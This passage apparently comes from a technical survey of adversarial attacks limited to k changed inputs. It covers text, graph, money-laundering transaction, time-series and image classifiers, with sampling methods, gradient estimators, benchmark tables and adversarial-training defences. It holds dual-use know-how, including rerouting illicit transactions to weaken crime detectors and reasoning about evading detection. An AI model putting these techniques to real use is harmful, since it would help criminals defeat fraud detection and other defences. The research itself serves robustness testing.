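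| Splice, k = 5 | 92.6% (8) | 83.7% (0.9) | 82.5% (4) | 80.5% (0.04) | 92.9% (3) |

PCAA roughly matches the most thorough search, and its running time hardly grows with k. Trying all combinations on IPS requires about 1.2 million trials at k = 2 and 1.3 billion at k = 3. Splice has only five categories, so the thorough search is quick and PCAA saves little time.

Xu, He and colleagues drew 100 samples for each of several values of ζ and counted a success if any sample within the budget fooled the model. These success rates can therefore be much higher than the success rate of a single draw. If 1% of draws succeed, 100 draws will include at least one success 63% of the time. The evaluation enforces a hard budget, but its results reflect both the learned distribution and the repeated trials.

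One result suggests that this gave PCAA an advantage. On AG's News with k = 1, PCAA succeeded on 46.3% of articles, against 41.2% for the thorough search. The search tries every replacement of every feature and keeps the one with the highest loss. Sometimes that replacement doesn't change the label but another would, so PCAA could do slightly better anyway, but this gap is surprisingly large.

An attack on text can be easy to notice even if it changes only a few words. For IMDB film reviews, the attack is limited to synonyms from a fixed list, yet one published example turns "The film looks great" into "The film expects great".

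### Training on categorical attacks

For adversarial training, Xu, He and colleagues fit a distribution to each training example, draw altered copies from it and train the classifier on those. The table gives error rates on AG's News.

| Training | Clean text | HotFlip attack | PCAA | Loss ranking, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.7% | 79.7% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| On HotFlip attacks | 14.0% | 60.1% | 63.5% | 64.3% |
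| On PCAA | 14.6% | 45.4% | 49.5% | 50.7% |

HotFlip is an older attack that uses gradients to choose character replacements. Training on PCAA protected better than training on HotFlip against every attack, including HotFlip itself, with a similar loss of accuracy on clean text. On IMDB, PCAA training cut a recurrent network's error under a genetic-algorithm attack from 92.6% to 22.3%. A defence called ASCC, which relies on similar words having similar numerical representations, did slightly better at 20.1%. PCAA training doesn't need that assumption, so it also suits data other than text.

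The thresholds ζ in the IMDB experiments are puzzlingly low. A draw changes nothing with probability e^(−C). Since C is at most ζ, and the highest ζ tested was 0.4, at least 67% of hard draws would leave the review unchanged. At ζ = 0.1, at least 90% would. Either much of this training used clean text, or the code used fractional samples or scaled C differently. Mixing extra clean reviews into the training changed the error rates by at most 0.6 percentage points, which would fit the first explanation.

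### Flipping edges in a graph

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. An attacker can mislead it by adding or deleting edges. The mask has one entry for each pair of nodes, and a 1 adds an edge between them if there was none and deletes the existing edge otherwise. For a graph of 2,800 nodes, the mask has about 3.9 million entries.

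Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, let each mask entry s_i take any value from 0 to 1 and require the entries to add up to at most k. Their attack has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the attack loss on the graph with fractional edges, and take a step along it.
2. Project the result back onto the allowed set.
3. Repeat these two steps, 200 times in their convergence tests.
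4. Treat each s_i as a probability, draw 20 masks of zeros and ones, and keep the most damaging one that flips at most k pairs.

The attack treats the entries as probabilities only in the last step. Until then, it optimises the damage from one fractional graph rather than the average damage from random graphs. The two can differ, as with the fractional masks for time series. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, recommend monitoring this difference, called the relaxation error.

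With a budget of 5% of the edges, the attack raised the error on Cora, a citation network, from 18.2% to 28.0%. A greedy attack on the same model raised it to 25.2%. Adversarial training at the same budget cut the error under attack to 22.0% without raising the clean error, but it hardly helped when the attack's budget was 10% of the edges, where the error was 32.1%, compared with 32.7% for the undefended model.

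### Projecting onto the budget

The projection finds the allowed point nearest to the result of the gradient step. First the attacker clips every entry to lie between 0 and 1. If the clipped entries add up to at most k, the attacker uses them as they are. Otherwise the attacker returns to the values before clipping, subtracts the same number μ from each, and clips again, choosing μ so that the sum is exactly k. Xu, Chen and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the nearest point.

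Suppose k = 2 and a gradient step gives (1.3, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2). Clipping gives a sum of 2.7, which is too high. The sum never rises as μ rises, so the attacker can find μ by bisection, halving an interval that contains it. Starting from the interval 0 to 1.3:

| μ tried | Sum after clipping | Next try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.90 | lower |
| 0.325 | 1.825 | lower |
| 0.1625 | 2.2125 | higher |
| 0.24375 | 2.0125 | slightly higher |

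The exact answer is μ = 0.25, which gives (1, 0.65, 0.35, 0). Halving the search interval twenty times determines μ to within about a millionth, however many entries there are.

Projecting directly onto masks of zeros and ones would stall the search. In an example from *Attack by Unlearning* (2026), a gradient step raises an entry from 0 to 0.2, and rounding returns it to 0. The paper's method instead stores each entry as an unrestricted number, maps it to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, and applies a hard projection only at the end.

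The penalty μ can undo a successful attack, because some attack losses have zero gradient once a node is misclassified. Each further step then subtracts μ from the values of the edge flips that caused the misclassification, with no gradient to offset it, until the node is classified correctly again. Geisler and colleagues found that such losses made the attack unstable. They instead used a loss that keeps pushing a node until it is safely past the decision boundary.

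### Discarding draws that exceed the budget

Projection only limits the average number of ones to k. Discarding every draw with more than k ones restores the hard limit. This takes little extra computation, because if the gates are independent and the average is at most k, a whole number, each draw has at least a 50% chance of staying within the limit. The chance that all 20 draws exceed it is therefore below one in a million.

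But the draws that remain have a different distribution. In the example above, entry 1 is always on, entry 2 is on with probability 0.65 and entry 3 with probability 0.35. Entries 2 and 3 are both on in 23% of draws, and the attacker discards those. Among the rest, entry 2 is on 55% of the time and entry 3 16%. The average number of ones falls from 2 to 1.71, and entries 2 and 3, which were independent, are never on together.

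Filtering can remove the draws that made the distribution effective. In the earlier two-input example, flipping a fair coin to decide whether to change each input does 1.5 damage on average. With k = 1, the attacker discards any draw that changes both inputs, which would do 4 damage, and the remaining draws average only 0.67. Keeping the best of several draws raises this to 1, but the attacker is then using a single chosen mask instead of a random one.

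Geisler and colleagues replace the first random draw with the mask that turns on the k largest probabilities. This mask always meets the budget and made their attack stronger, "at the cost of a potential bias". *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes an attack that uses only this mask. That saves model runs but ignores how edge flips combine. If the two most probable flips both mislead the same node, the second may be wasted, and a random draw that includes a less probable flip may do more damage.

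### Searching a small part of a large graph

Large graphs have too many pairs of nodes to store a probability for each one. Geisler and colleagues therefore developed projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which optimises a random block of pairs at a time. After each step, it keeps the pairs with useful probabilities and replaces the others with new random pairs. Late in the attack, it stops replacing pairs and only refines the probabilities of those in the block.

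On a citation graph with 2,800 nodes, flipping 10% of the edges cut a standard network's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5% with PR-BCD and to 66.2% with the full method, so the smaller search did not weaken the attack there. A greedy version cut that network's accuracy slightly further, to 62.2%, but was less effective against some defended networks. On a graph of 2.4 million products, flipping about 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, the level of a model that ignores the graph.

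PR-BCD follows the gradient of whichever model it attacks, so it is also useful for testing defences. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) reports that one defence, Cosine-GCN, looked somewhat robust to an attack not designed for it but did slightly worse than the undefended model under PR-BCD. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) extends the same principle to attacks that alter the graph before training.

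### Rerouting payments

*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) combines edge probabilities with a distribution over categories to attack a network that looks for money laundering in transactions between accounts. The attacker reroutes each transaction j with probability p_j and draws the new recipient from a separate distribution. This distribution excludes the old recipient, so every rerouting is a real change and the expected number of changes is exactly the sum of the p_j. The attacker can therefore project the probabilities so that their sum meets the budget, without a substitute for the count such as PCAA's cross-entropy.

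In the more realistic test, launderers may reroute only their own illicit transactions, and only to other criminal accounts. The attacker draws 50 sets of changes, each with exactly k reroutings, and keeps the most damaging set. Rerouting half of the illicit transactions reduced the detector's PR-AUC, a score that combines precision and recall, by up to a fifth, while rerouting 5% or less reduced it by under 5%.

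The random baseline also kept the best of 50 draws, so this comparison, unlike the tests of PCAA, isolates the effect of learning the distribution. Random rerouting did much less damage than the learned attack at large budgets, but the gap varied between detectors. On a second architecture, with half of the illicit transactions rerouted, the learned attack reduced PR-AUC by 24% on one dataset, while random rerouting reduced it by 4%. On another dataset, the reductions were only 3% and 2%.

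Learning the attack distribution helped less when the attacker could reroute any transaction to any account. With 10% of all transactions rerouted, the learned attack cut PR-AUC by 39–70%, and random rerouting cut it by 19–64%. On the two larger datasets, these reductions differed by at most six percentage points.

Adversarial training worked well against the restricted attack. After training with 20% of illicit transactions rerouted, the detector lost no more performance under a learned attack on 50% of them than the undefended detector lost under random rerouting.

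### Formula, penalty or projection

The sparse layer, PCAA and the graph attacks limit the number of changes in different ways, and the type of limit affects which attacks they can learn. A simple test is whether the attacker can learn to always change the same three inputs when k = 3.

| Control on the count | Average budget during training | Highest equal probability for three inputs |
|---|---|---|
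| Built into the formula (sparse layer, ten series) | Always met | 55% |
| Cross-entropy penalty (PCAA, C = ζ = 3) | Met if the penalty holds C to ζ | 63% |
| Projection (graph attacks) | Met after every step | 100% |

The sparse layer's formula needs no extra step or tuning, but it can't concentrate fully on a few inputs. A penalty is easy to add to any loss, and raising ζ allows more concentration but weakens the limit on all other distributions. The attacker has to find values of ζ and λ that work, so Xu, He and colleagues tried several thresholds. Projection can reach every set of inclusion probabilities that meets the average budget, including a fixed mask, and needs only a short bisection after each step.

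None of these controls limits how many inputs a single draw attacks, but with any of them the attacker can discard draws that exceed k. In Liu and colleagues' forecasting attack, the attacker could drop the formula, store the nine inclusion probabilities directly and project them after each step. Enforcing k by discarding draws would then take a few extra draws.

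## Distributions that select exactly k inputs every time

The graph attacks use projection to keep to an average budget, then discard any draw with more than k ones. Discarding draws is unnecessary, because whenever the inclusion probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to k, some distribution over k-hot masks has those inclusion probabilities. An attacker can therefore learn the probabilities by gradient descent and still change exactly k inputs in every draw. An average budget isn't needed to get a gradient, though some attackers may prefer one because it can allow more damage.

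### Systematic sampling

Systematic sampling, a method that statisticians use to choose survey respondents, proves that such a distribution always exists:

1. Lay the inputs end to end on a line from 0 to k, giving input i a segment of length r_i.
2. Draw one random number u, uniform between 0 and 1.
3. Put marks at u, u + 1, u + 2 and so on up to u + k − 1, and select every input whose segment contains a mark.

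No segment is longer than 1, and a boundary point belongs to the segment on its right. The k marks are one unit apart, so no segment contains two of them, and they select k different inputs. A segment of length r_i contains a mark with probability r_i because u is uniform.

For example, with k = 2 and inclusion probabilities (0.5, 0.7, 0.8), the segments run from 0 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 1.2, and from 1.2 to 2.

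| Value of u | Inputs selected | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 and 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1 and 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 and 3 | 0.5 |

Input 1 is in the first two pairs, so its inclusion probability is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, as required. Independent gates with the same three probabilities would all be on in 28% of draws.

If the probabilities add up to less than k, systematic sampling selects a number of inputs equal to the sum rounded down or up, which never exceeds k. Liu and colleagues could therefore keep their learned inclusion probabilities and replace only the final draw. With k = 5 and nine gates at ½, their independent draws alter more than five series 25.4% of the time. Systematic sampling would alter four series in half of the draws and five in the other half. In the graph example with k = 2, projection gave (1, 0.65, 0.35, 0), and discarding the oversized draws cut the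 second and third probabilities to 0.55 and 0.16. Systematic sampling preserves both probabilities because it picks entries 1 and 2 in 65% of draws and entries 1 and 3 in the other 35%.

The average loss has a usable gradient too. With probabilities (0.5, 0.7, 0.8) it is

0.2 × J(1, 2) + 0.3 × J(1, 3) + 0.5 × J(2, 3),

where J(1, 2) is the loss when the attacker changes inputs 1 and 2. Moving 0.01 of probability from input 1 to input 2 makes the pair {1, 3} less likely by 0.01 and {2, 3} more likely by 0.01. The average loss then changes by 0.01 × (J(2, 3) − J(1, 3)), which is 0.01 times the full effect of replacing input 1 with input 2. The calculation uses only masks of zeros and ones.

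As u goes from 0 to 1, the mask changes only when a mark crosses a boundary between segments. With n inputs whose probabilities add up to k, at most n different masks can occur, so the attacker can compute the average loss and its gradient exactly with at most n runs of the model. The gradient doesn't exist at the few points where two crossings coincide. With nine candidate series, each step takes at most nine runs.

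Having so few masks also restricts which inputs can change together. With k = 2 and four inputs, each with inclusion probability ½, systematic sampling produces only {1, 3} and {2, 4}, so inputs 1 and 2 never change together, even if that pair would do the most damage. An attacker can shuffle the inputs before each draw, which allows more combinations without changing the inclusion probabilities. The average loss then covers many more masks, so the attacker has to estimate it from samples.

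### Independent gates conditioned on their total

An attacker could also draw independent gates and keep the draw only if exactly k are on. With ten gates at ½ and k = 5, this would take about four attempts on average. *SIMPLE* (Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) shows how to draw from the same distribution without rejecting any attempts.

Each input has a weight w_i equal to the odds of its gate, p_i/(1 − p_i), where p_i is the probability that the gate is on before conditioning on exactly k gates being on. The probability of a k-hot mask is the product of the weights of its selected inputs, divided by Z, the sum of these products over all k-hot masks. With weights (1, 2, 3) and k = 2, the products are 2 for {1, 2}, 3 for {1, 3} and 6 for {2, 3}, so Z is 11. The inclusion probabilities, which add up to k, are (2 + 3)/11 = 5/11 for input 1, (2 + 6)/11 = 8/11 for input 2 and (3 + 6)/11 = 9/11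 for input 3.

The attacker finds Z by building a table one input at a time, because listing every mask would take too long with many inputs. Each entry in the table is the sum of the products over all ways to select a given number of the inputs considered so far.

| Inputs considered | None selected | One selected | Two selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
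| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

Each entry is the one above it plus the new input's weight times the entry above and to the left. The last entry is 2 + 3 × 3 = 11. This is the recursion that gives the chance of exceeding k, with weights in place of probabilities. The recursion takes about n × k steps, so for 369 candidate series and k = 5 the attacker makes fewer than 2,000 updates instead of summing about 55 billion products.

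The same table gives an exact sampler that works backwards from the last input. Input 3 is on with probability 3 × 3/11 = 9/11, which is its weight times the sum for selecting one of the other two inputs, divided by Z. If input 3 is on, one more input is needed, and input 2 is on with probability 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. The pair {2, 3} therefore has probability 9/11 × 2/3 = 6/11, which equals the product of the two weights divided by Z.

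Ahmed and colleagues also prove that each inclusion probability r_i is the derivative of log Z with respect to log w_i, where Z is this normalising sum. For input 1, the derivative is w_1(w_2 + w_3)/Z = 5/11. Standard automatic differentiation software can therefore compute all the inclusion probabilities from the table, and then their derivatives.

An attacker can choose weights that produce any inclusion probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 that add up to k. For example, weights of 6, 10 and 15 give the probabilities (0.5, 0.7, 0.8) used above. The attacker can also concentrate on three series as closely as they like by giving them very large weights. The sparse layer's formula doesn't allow that degree of concentration.

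Conditioned gates can't produce every distribution over k-hot masks, though. Suppose series 1 and 2 work only as a pair, and so do series 3 and 4. An attacker with k = 2 might want to pick {1, 2} half the time and {3, 4} the other half. With conditioned gates, the probability of {1, 2} times that of {3, 4} always equals the probability of {1, 3} times that of {2, 4}, because both products contain all four weights. The attacker would therefore sometimes pick the useless pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4} too. Systematic sampling can produce the desired mixture if the attacker orders the series 1, 3, 2, 4.

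### The SIMPLE gradient estimator

The attacker still needs to know how to adjust the weights. SIMPLE, the estimator that Ahmed and colleagues propose, applies the straight-through idea to the whole mask instead of to single gates:

1. Draw an exact k-hot mask and run the model with it.
2. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to every mask entry, including those that are off.
3. Multiply these slopes by the derivatives of the inclusion probabilities with respect to the log-weights.

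Because exactly k inputs are selected, the derivatives in step 3 include the effect of each input's weight on the other inputs' inclusion probabilities. For example, with three equal weights and k = 2, raising the log-weight of input 1 by a small amount raises its inclusion probability by 2/9 of that amount and lowers each of the other two probabilities by 1/9 of that amount.

Suppose an attack alters two of three series, chosen with equal weights. The series shift the forecast by 1, 2 and 3, and the damage is the square of the total shift, so the three possible pairs do damage of 9, 16 and 25. The true derivatives of the average damage with respect to the three log-weights are −2.78, 0.22 and 2.56. The derivative for series 1 is negative, even though altering it does some damage, because selecting it more often leaves less room for the stronger series. SIMPLE's estimates average −2.67, 0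 and 2.67, so they have the right sign for series 1 and 3 but miss the small benefit of selecting series 2 more often.

SIMPLE's estimates also vary less. For series 1, the standard deviation of one estimate is 0.5, compared with 2.2 for REINFORCE with the average damage as its baseline. An attacker who wants unbiased estimates can still use REINFORCE. Its multiplier for input i is m_i − r_i, which always lies between −1 and 1.

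SIMPLE gives the exact gradient on every draw if each input adds a fixed amount of damage regardless of the others, and if this also holds for fractional masks. Its bias comes from the curvature of the loss, as with straight-through estimates for single gates.

Ahmed and colleagues measured the bias and variance of gradient estimators on a problem with ten inputs and k = 5, small enough to compute the exact gradient from all 252 masks. REINFORCE had no bias but high variance. I-MLE, which draws approximate samples, had very little variance but a large bias, because its samples were mostly the single most probable mask. SIMPLE did well on both measures, and its single-sample estimates were, on average, the closest in direction to the exact gradient.

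That test was easier than attacking a forecaster would be. Its loss was the squared distance between the mask and a fixed random vector. For masks with exactly five ones, this distance is a constant plus a fixed contribution from each selected input, so the inputs don't interact. In a forecaster, the effect of altering one series may depend heavily on which others the attacker alters.

### Adding noise and taking the k largest

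Another method draws a random k-hot mask with less computation and no table. The attacker adds independent Gumbel noise, as in Gumbel-softmax, to the logarithm of each weight and selects the k inputs with the largest totals. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) prove in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* that this is equivalent to drawing k inputs one at a time without replacement, each with probability proportional to its weight among the inputs that remain.

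With weights (1, 2, 3), the chance of picking input 1 and then input 2 is 1/6 × 2/5, and the chance of the opposite order is 2/6 × 1/4. The pair {1, 2} therefore has probability 0.15, which differs from its probability under the conditioned gates with the same weights.

| Method | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | Inclusion probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned gates | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45, 0.73, 0.82 |
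| Gumbel top-k | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.42, 0.73, 0.85 |

Inclusion probabilities are not proportional to the weights in either case. Kool and colleagues point out that if k = n, every input is included with probability 1, whatever its weight.

Gumbel top-k needs only one random number per input and a partial sort. But the probability of a set is a sum over every order in which its inputs could have been drawn, and for k = 10 there are 3.6 million orders. An attacker using REINFORCE can avoid this sum by using the probability of the order that was drawn, which is a product of k simple fractions and still gives an unbiased gradient.

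Xie and Ermon (2019), in *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations*, instead make the selection soft so that the attacker can get a pathwise gradient. Their method applies softmax k times to the noisy scores. After each round, it lowers each input's score according to the weight that input just received, and at the end it adds up the k sets of weights. The resulting mask always sums to k, but it has exactly k ones only in the limit as the temperature approaches zero. At any other temperature, it changes every input at least slightly. An attacker therefore has to train on masks that change more than k inputs, then switch to hard masks for the attack itself.

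As with binary Concrete, a low temperature makes the gradient noisier. It can also distort the mask. In Xie and Ermon's example, the temperature is 0.4 and both of two inputs must be selected, so the correct mask is (1, 1). The relaxation instead assigns 1.05 to the input with the lower score and 0.95 to the other. In a forecasting attack, a value of 1.05 would push a change that is already at the cap η to 5% above it. Xie and Ermon prove that at temperatures of 1 or more, an input with a lower score can't get a larger mask value than one with a higher score.

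They tested the relaxation on choosing the ten words of a film review that best explain a classifier's prediction. An earlier method, L2X, combines ten independent choices, so it never exceeds the limit but can pick the same word more than once and end up with fewer than ten. In one example, L2X left some words out of a six-word review, although the limit allowed all of them, and the classifier's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52. Over the whole dataset, choosing without replacement had a small advantage. The classifier made the same prediction from the chosen words as from the full review for 91.7% of reviews, compared with 90.7% for L2X.

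Ahmed and colleagues compared SIMPLE with this relaxation on beer reviews, where a network had to predict a rating from a few selected words. For aroma ratings, SIMPLE had a lower squared error with five words (0.0227 against 0.0257) and with ten (0.0223 against 0.0267), but a higher one with fifteen (0.0320 against 0.0252). Its fifteen words still agreed better with the ones human annotators had marked. Training on exact masks therefore seems to help in most cases, but not all.

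### Hard selection with a soft backward pass

Attacks on images often learn a score for each pixel instead of a distribution. In Sparse-PGD, Zhong and Liu set the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and run the model with that mask applied, so every attempt changes at most k pixels. They compute the gradient as if the mask were a sigmoid of the scores, ignoring the selection step. The score of a pixel outside the mask can then rise if its proposed colour change seems likely to help the attack.

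The colours of pixels outside the mask don't affect the loss, so they get no gradient. Zhong and Liu use two versions of the attack. The projected version updates only the colours of the selected pixels, which refines the current mask. The unprojected version updates all the colours, weighting each pixel by its sigmoid value, so that a newly selected pixel already has a useful colour.

Neither version is always better. Zhong and Liu tested both with 20 attacked pixels on CIFAR-10 classifiers trained against dense perturbations. One classifier was still right on 9.0% of images under the projected version and 15.6% under the unprojected one. Another was right on 13.5% and 12.0%. Croce and Hein's projected gradient descent left the two classifiers right on 25.2% and 31.8%, so both versions were much stronger. Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients, was stronger than both versions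 on the first classifier, with 6.1%, but weaker than both on the second, with 14.9%.

The sigmoid has a drawback. The hard mask depends only on the order of the scores, so raising every score by the same amount changes nothing. But the sigmoid of each score depends on that score alone, so the gradient can push all the scores up together. LapSum, a soft selection method from 2025, avoids this by sharing one threshold b among all the inputs:

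p_i = F((r_i − b)/t), with b chosen so that p_1 + … + p_n = k.

Here r_i is the score of input i (not an inclusion probability), t is a temperature, and F is the cumulative distribution function of the Laplace distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, k = 1 and t = 0.1, the threshold is 0.766 and the soft mask is (0.870, 0.095, 0.035). Raising the second score to 0.61 doesn't change the hard mask but changes the soft mask to (0.865, 0.102, 0.034). The second input gains exactly what the others lose. In the backward pass, each input's slope therefore matters only relative to a weighted average of all the slopes.

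*Fast LapSum* (Antczak, Książek and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search for b. It uses a random sample of the scores to find a narrow range that probably contains the threshold, sorts only the scores in that range, and checks that the threshold lies there. For a million scores, this took 0.92 milliseconds, compared with 41 for the original method. The paper calls LapSum "budget-exact" because the soft mask's values sum to the budget, but every input still gets a value above zero. The attack keeps the hard budget because it runs the model on a hard mask and uses LapSum only for the gradient.

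They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, allowing each attack up to 500 steps and three restarts. The table gives the percentage of photographs on which each attack changed the label.

| Classifier and budget | Fast LapSum | Sparse-PGD | Croce and Hein's projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, 10 pixels | 11.9 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| ConvNeXt, 100 pixels | 78.6 | 47.0 | 20.3 |
| ConvNeXt, 500 pixels | 100.0 | 94.6 | 82.5 |
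| ResNet-50, 10 pixels | 24.5 | 15.5 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-50, 100 pixels | 92.6 | 66.3 | 48.2 |
| ResNet-50, 500 pixels | 100.0 | 98.2 | 91.8 |

A photograph at this resolution typically has about 50,000 pixels, so 100 pixels is 0.2% of the image. The Fast LapSum attack was also quicker, taking 3.3 seconds per attempt on ConvNeXt compared with 6.2 for Sparse-PGD. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from LapSum's soft mask, because Fast LapSum also uses a margin loss (the gap between the correct label's score and the best wrong one), while Sparse-PGD normally uses cross-entropy.

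On ten larger photographs of 2.4 to 3 million pixels, the attack never succeeded when it attacked 500 pixels or fewer. It succeeded on four of the photographs when it attacked 1,000 pixels and on eight when it attacked 2,000. The original LapSum method succeeded equally often but took about twice as long.

### One mask or many

Both of these attacks learn a single mask. Sparse-PGD's random restarts change where the search begins, but once the scores are fixed, it always selects the same k inputs. To get a distribution, the attacker can add fresh Gumbel noise to the scores before each selection. The masks then follow the Gumbel top-k distribution exactly, and the attacker can keep the same soft backward pass. The attacker can also treat LapSum's soft mask as inclusion probabilities, which already add up to k, and draw masks from them by systematic sampling.

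Training only to maximize damage would probably remove most of this randomness. Under a hard budget, the average damage over random masks can't exceed the damage from the best single mask, so the attacker gains by pushing the scores apart until the noise rarely changes which inputs are selected. With two inputs and k = 1, if the scores differ by 10, the lower-scoring input has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being selected.

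An attacker who wants the masks to keep varying can add a reward for entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Ahmed and colleagues compute the entropy of conditioned gates exactly, using a recursion much like the one for Z. With weights (1, 2, 3) and k = 2, the entropy is 0.995, close to the maximum of 1.099 for three equally likely pairs.

### Proposing with the gradient and accepting with the loss

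SIMPLE, Sparse-PGD and Fast LapSum all estimate the effect of switching an input on from the slope of the loss while the input is off. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests this estimate on image classifiers by stopping a search partway, predicting from the slope how much adding each pixel should help, and then adding the pixel to measure the actual effect. On nine CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist dense perturbations, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.10 to 0.28. On five ImageNet classifiers it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04, so the predictions were almost useless or slightly misleading. On two classifiers trained against Sparse-PGD, the predicted ranking of the pixels was reversed.

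The slope was a better guide to which pixels to remove than to which to add. On four robust ImageNet classifiers, its rank correlation with the true effect was 0.63 to 0.65 for removing a pixel and 0.06 to 0.12 for adding one.

The resulting attack, Gradient-guided Random Search, uses the slope to suggest changes but never to decide whether to keep them. It starts with k random pixels and repeats these steps:

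1. Compute the slopes at the current image with one backward pass.
2. Draw a few new pixels by Gumbel top-k, favouring those with the best predicted effect only slightly.
3. Draw the same number of current pixels to remove, following the predictions more closely.
4. Set each colour channel of the new pixels to its minimum or maximum, whichever the slope favours.
5. Run the model on the new image and keep the change only if the loss improves.

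The attack also doesn't propose the same pixel twice between accepted changes. Every image it tries has k selected pixels, so the attack always stays within the hard budget.

A simplified calculation in the paper shows why the last step matters. Suppose that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful to the attacker, that each adds the same damage, and that an attacker with k = 20 needs at least ten of them. If the gradient gives no information and the attacker accepts every change, each mask has at most a 1 in 70 million chance of succeeding. An attacker who swaps random pixels and keeps only the improvements needs about 300 steps.

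The experiments agree. When the researchers made their attack accept every change, it failed on an additional 9 to 29 percentage points of images.

The table gives the percentage of images that a classifier still got right after each attack ran for up to 10,000 steps. Sparse-AutoAttack counts an image as broken if Sparse-RS or either version of Sparse-PGD succeeds.

| Classifier | k | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | Gradient-guided search |
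|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on dense perturbations | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with sTRADES | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

Across 18 main settings, the new attack was significantly stronger than Sparse-AutoAttack on eight and significantly weaker on one, the second row of the table. On CIFAR-10 it took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, compared with 527 to 699 for running all three older attacks in full. It still misses some images that the older attacks break. On XCiT, the old and new attacks together left 23.4% of images correctly classified, so each alone overstates the classifier's robustness.

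These results also suggest that Fast LapSum may beat Sparse-PGD mainly on speed. In the tests by Antczak and colleagues, Sparse-PGD with 100 pixels and at most 500 steps per attempt fooled ResNet-50 on only 66.3% of the photographs. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a standard ResNet-50 classified only 0.3% of images correctly when attacked by the projected version with 100 pixels and 10,000 steps. The two ResNet-50 models may not be identical, and neither paper compares Fast LapSum with the gradient-guided search.

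An attacker could adapt the propose-and-accept method to choose among hundreds of series. The method moves every value to its limit, which makes sense for causing a misclassification but could overshoot a particular target forecast, so the attacker would have to adjust the magnitudes after each swap. DeepVAR's loss is also an average over random forecasts, so the attacker should use the same random numbers when comparing two masks. Otherwise, a worse mask could look better by chance.

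### Comparing the methods

| Method | Budget kept | Randomness | Gradient bias | Main cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic sampling, fixed order | Exactly k | At most n different masks | None | Up to n model runs for the exact gradient |
| Conditioned gates with REINFORCE | Exactly k | Any k-hot mask | None, but noisy | About nk operations and one model run |
| Conditioned gates with SIMPLE | Exactly k | Any k-hot mask | Biased if the loss is curved | About nk operations, one forward and one backward pass |
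| Relaxed Gumbel top-k | Sum is k, but every input changes | Soft masks that vary with the noise | Biased, less so at low temperatures | k rounds of softmax, one forward and one backward pass |
| Sparse-PGD | At most k | One mask, apart from restarts | Biased | Selecting the k highest scores, one forward and one backward pass |
| Fast LapSum attack | At most k | One mask, unless the attacker adds noise | Biased | Roughly n operations, one forward and one backward pass |
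| Gradient-guided search | At most k | Random search that returns one mask | Affects the suggestions but not what the attack accepts | One forward and one backward pass |

For the forecasting attack with nine candidate series, systematic sampling is probably the easiest replacement for the sparse layer's independent gates. It gives an exact gradient with at most nine model runs per step and never alters more than k series. With hundreds of series, those runs take a lot of compute, and conditioned gates are more practical. An attacker could train them with SIMPLE and check the result with REINFORCE, because the measurements on image classifiers show that slopes can be very misleading when each change is large.

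## Whether random masks are harder to detect

Liu and colleagues say their experiments show that drawing the mask at random "appears to make the attack stronger and harder to detect". The experiments measure the attack's strength, but they include no detector. Every result is some kind of forecasting error, which doesn't show how often a detector would have flagged the attack.

The claim that random masks are harder to detect therefore rests on an argument. Liu and colleagues expect the randomness in the size of each change and in the choice of series to hide the attack. They also describe the choice of time steps as random, but the published sparse layer has only one gate per series, so on the Electricity dataset the attacker alters a chosen series for all 96 hours of its history.

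The changes can be large as well. Liu and colleagues introduce the cap η to avoid outlier detection, but as written it is half the largest past value in the whole table, not in the series under attack. If the largest past reading in the table is 1,000 units and one customer's readings peak at 50, the attacker may add 500 units to that customer's readings, ten times their peak. Liu and colleagues plot examples of an altered series but don't report how large the changes typically were.

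### What a random choice can hide

A defender's test has two error rates that matter here: how often it raises a false alarm on clean data, and how often it catches an attack. The best possible trade-off depends on the likelihood ratio L, which is the probability density of the observed data under attack divided by its density without one. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (L − 1)² over clean data. If the false alarm rate is α, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

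detection rate ≤ α + √(α(1 − α)χ²).

A small divergence therefore guarantees that every test will miss most attacks. A large one guarantees nothing.

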